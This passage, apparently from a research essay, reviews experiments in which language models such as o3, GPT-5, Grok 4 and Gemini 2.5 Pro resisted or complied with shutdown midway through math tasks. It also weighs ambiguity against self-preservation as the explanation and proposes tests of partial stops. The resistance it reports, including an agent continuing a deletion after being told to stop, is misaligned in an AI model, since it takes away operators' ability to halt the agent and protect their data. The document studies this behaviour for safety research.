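None of these tests shows how an agent responds to a limit that arrives halfway through a job. Astra might respect a ban on deleting data when the ban is in its initial instructions but overlook the same ban when it arrives two hours into the job. Control runs in which the operator gives the limit at the start would measure the difference.

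### How often models resist a full shutdown

Most experiments on stopping language-model agents concern full shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports a study by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen models a series of math problems and told them partway through that the next request for a problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

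Instructions changed these rates a great deal. When the researchers told the models to comply with a shutdown, GPT-5 resisted in 0% of runs, o3 in 2% and Grok 4 in 72%. Grok 4's rate fell only to 67% when they explained that this applied even if it interfered with the task. It fell to 2% when they said the shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With no advance warning about shutdown, the model complied immediately in 7% of 1,000 runs. Compliance rose to 84% when the instructions told it to allow a shutdown, and to 100% when they said shutdown took priority and explained how to comply. It stayed at 100% when the researchers added that they would wipe the model and replace it with a newer one. The clearer instructions also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini,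 in 500 runs each.

The 7% isn't comparable with the rates for the other models, because Google DeepMind counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even a brief look around before shutting down. A model with 100% compliance over 1,000 runs could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.3%.

The Google DeepMind researchers conclude that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour better than a drive to survive does. The instructions required the models to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, but didn't specify which took priority. Some models may also have mistaken the shutdown message for part of the challenge. In runs where Gemini did not comply at once, its reasoning mentioned this possibility in 33% of cases without a warning and 89% with one.

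A critic objected beneath the post that a model can work out that staying on helps it finish almost any task, and that it complies only because it currently gives explicit instructions more weight. The critic added that developers can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut this reasoning might suggest. One of the researchers answered that the results fit a narrower explanation, that the model avoids shutdown only because it would stop the current task. He accepted that the results don't rule out a more general tendency to self-preservation.

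*Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds that the study by Schlatter and colleagues used a single task with no serious harm at stake, and that most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one model. These are good reasons not to predict catastrophe from these rates, but they are less reassuring for an operator, because an agent that continues a deletion out of confusion destroys the same records as one that continues on purpose.

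A partial stop may also be more likely to confuse the agent. A shutdown order only has to take priority over the task, but an order to cancel the deletion and finish the move tells the agent both to stop and to continue, so it has to work out which actions each instruction covers. Because wording affected shutdown rates so much, testers should try several wordings for every kind of stop before they attribute a difference in results to scope.

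None of these studies compares a full shutdown with a partial stop in the same model, and there seems to be no published study that does. The comparison would also bear on the dispute about motives, because the two explanations make different predictions:

| What the order does | If the model mainly wants to finish the task | If the model mainly wants to stay on |
|---|---|---|
| Shuts the model down before the task is finished | Resists | Resists |
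| Shuts the model down after the task is finished | Complies | Resists |
| Cancels the rest of the task but leaves the model running | Resists | Complies |

Google DeepMind tested the second case, and all three models complied every time, which favours the first explanation. Researchers could test the third case, a partial stop, in the same setting with a message that cancels the remaining problems and gives the model something else to do.
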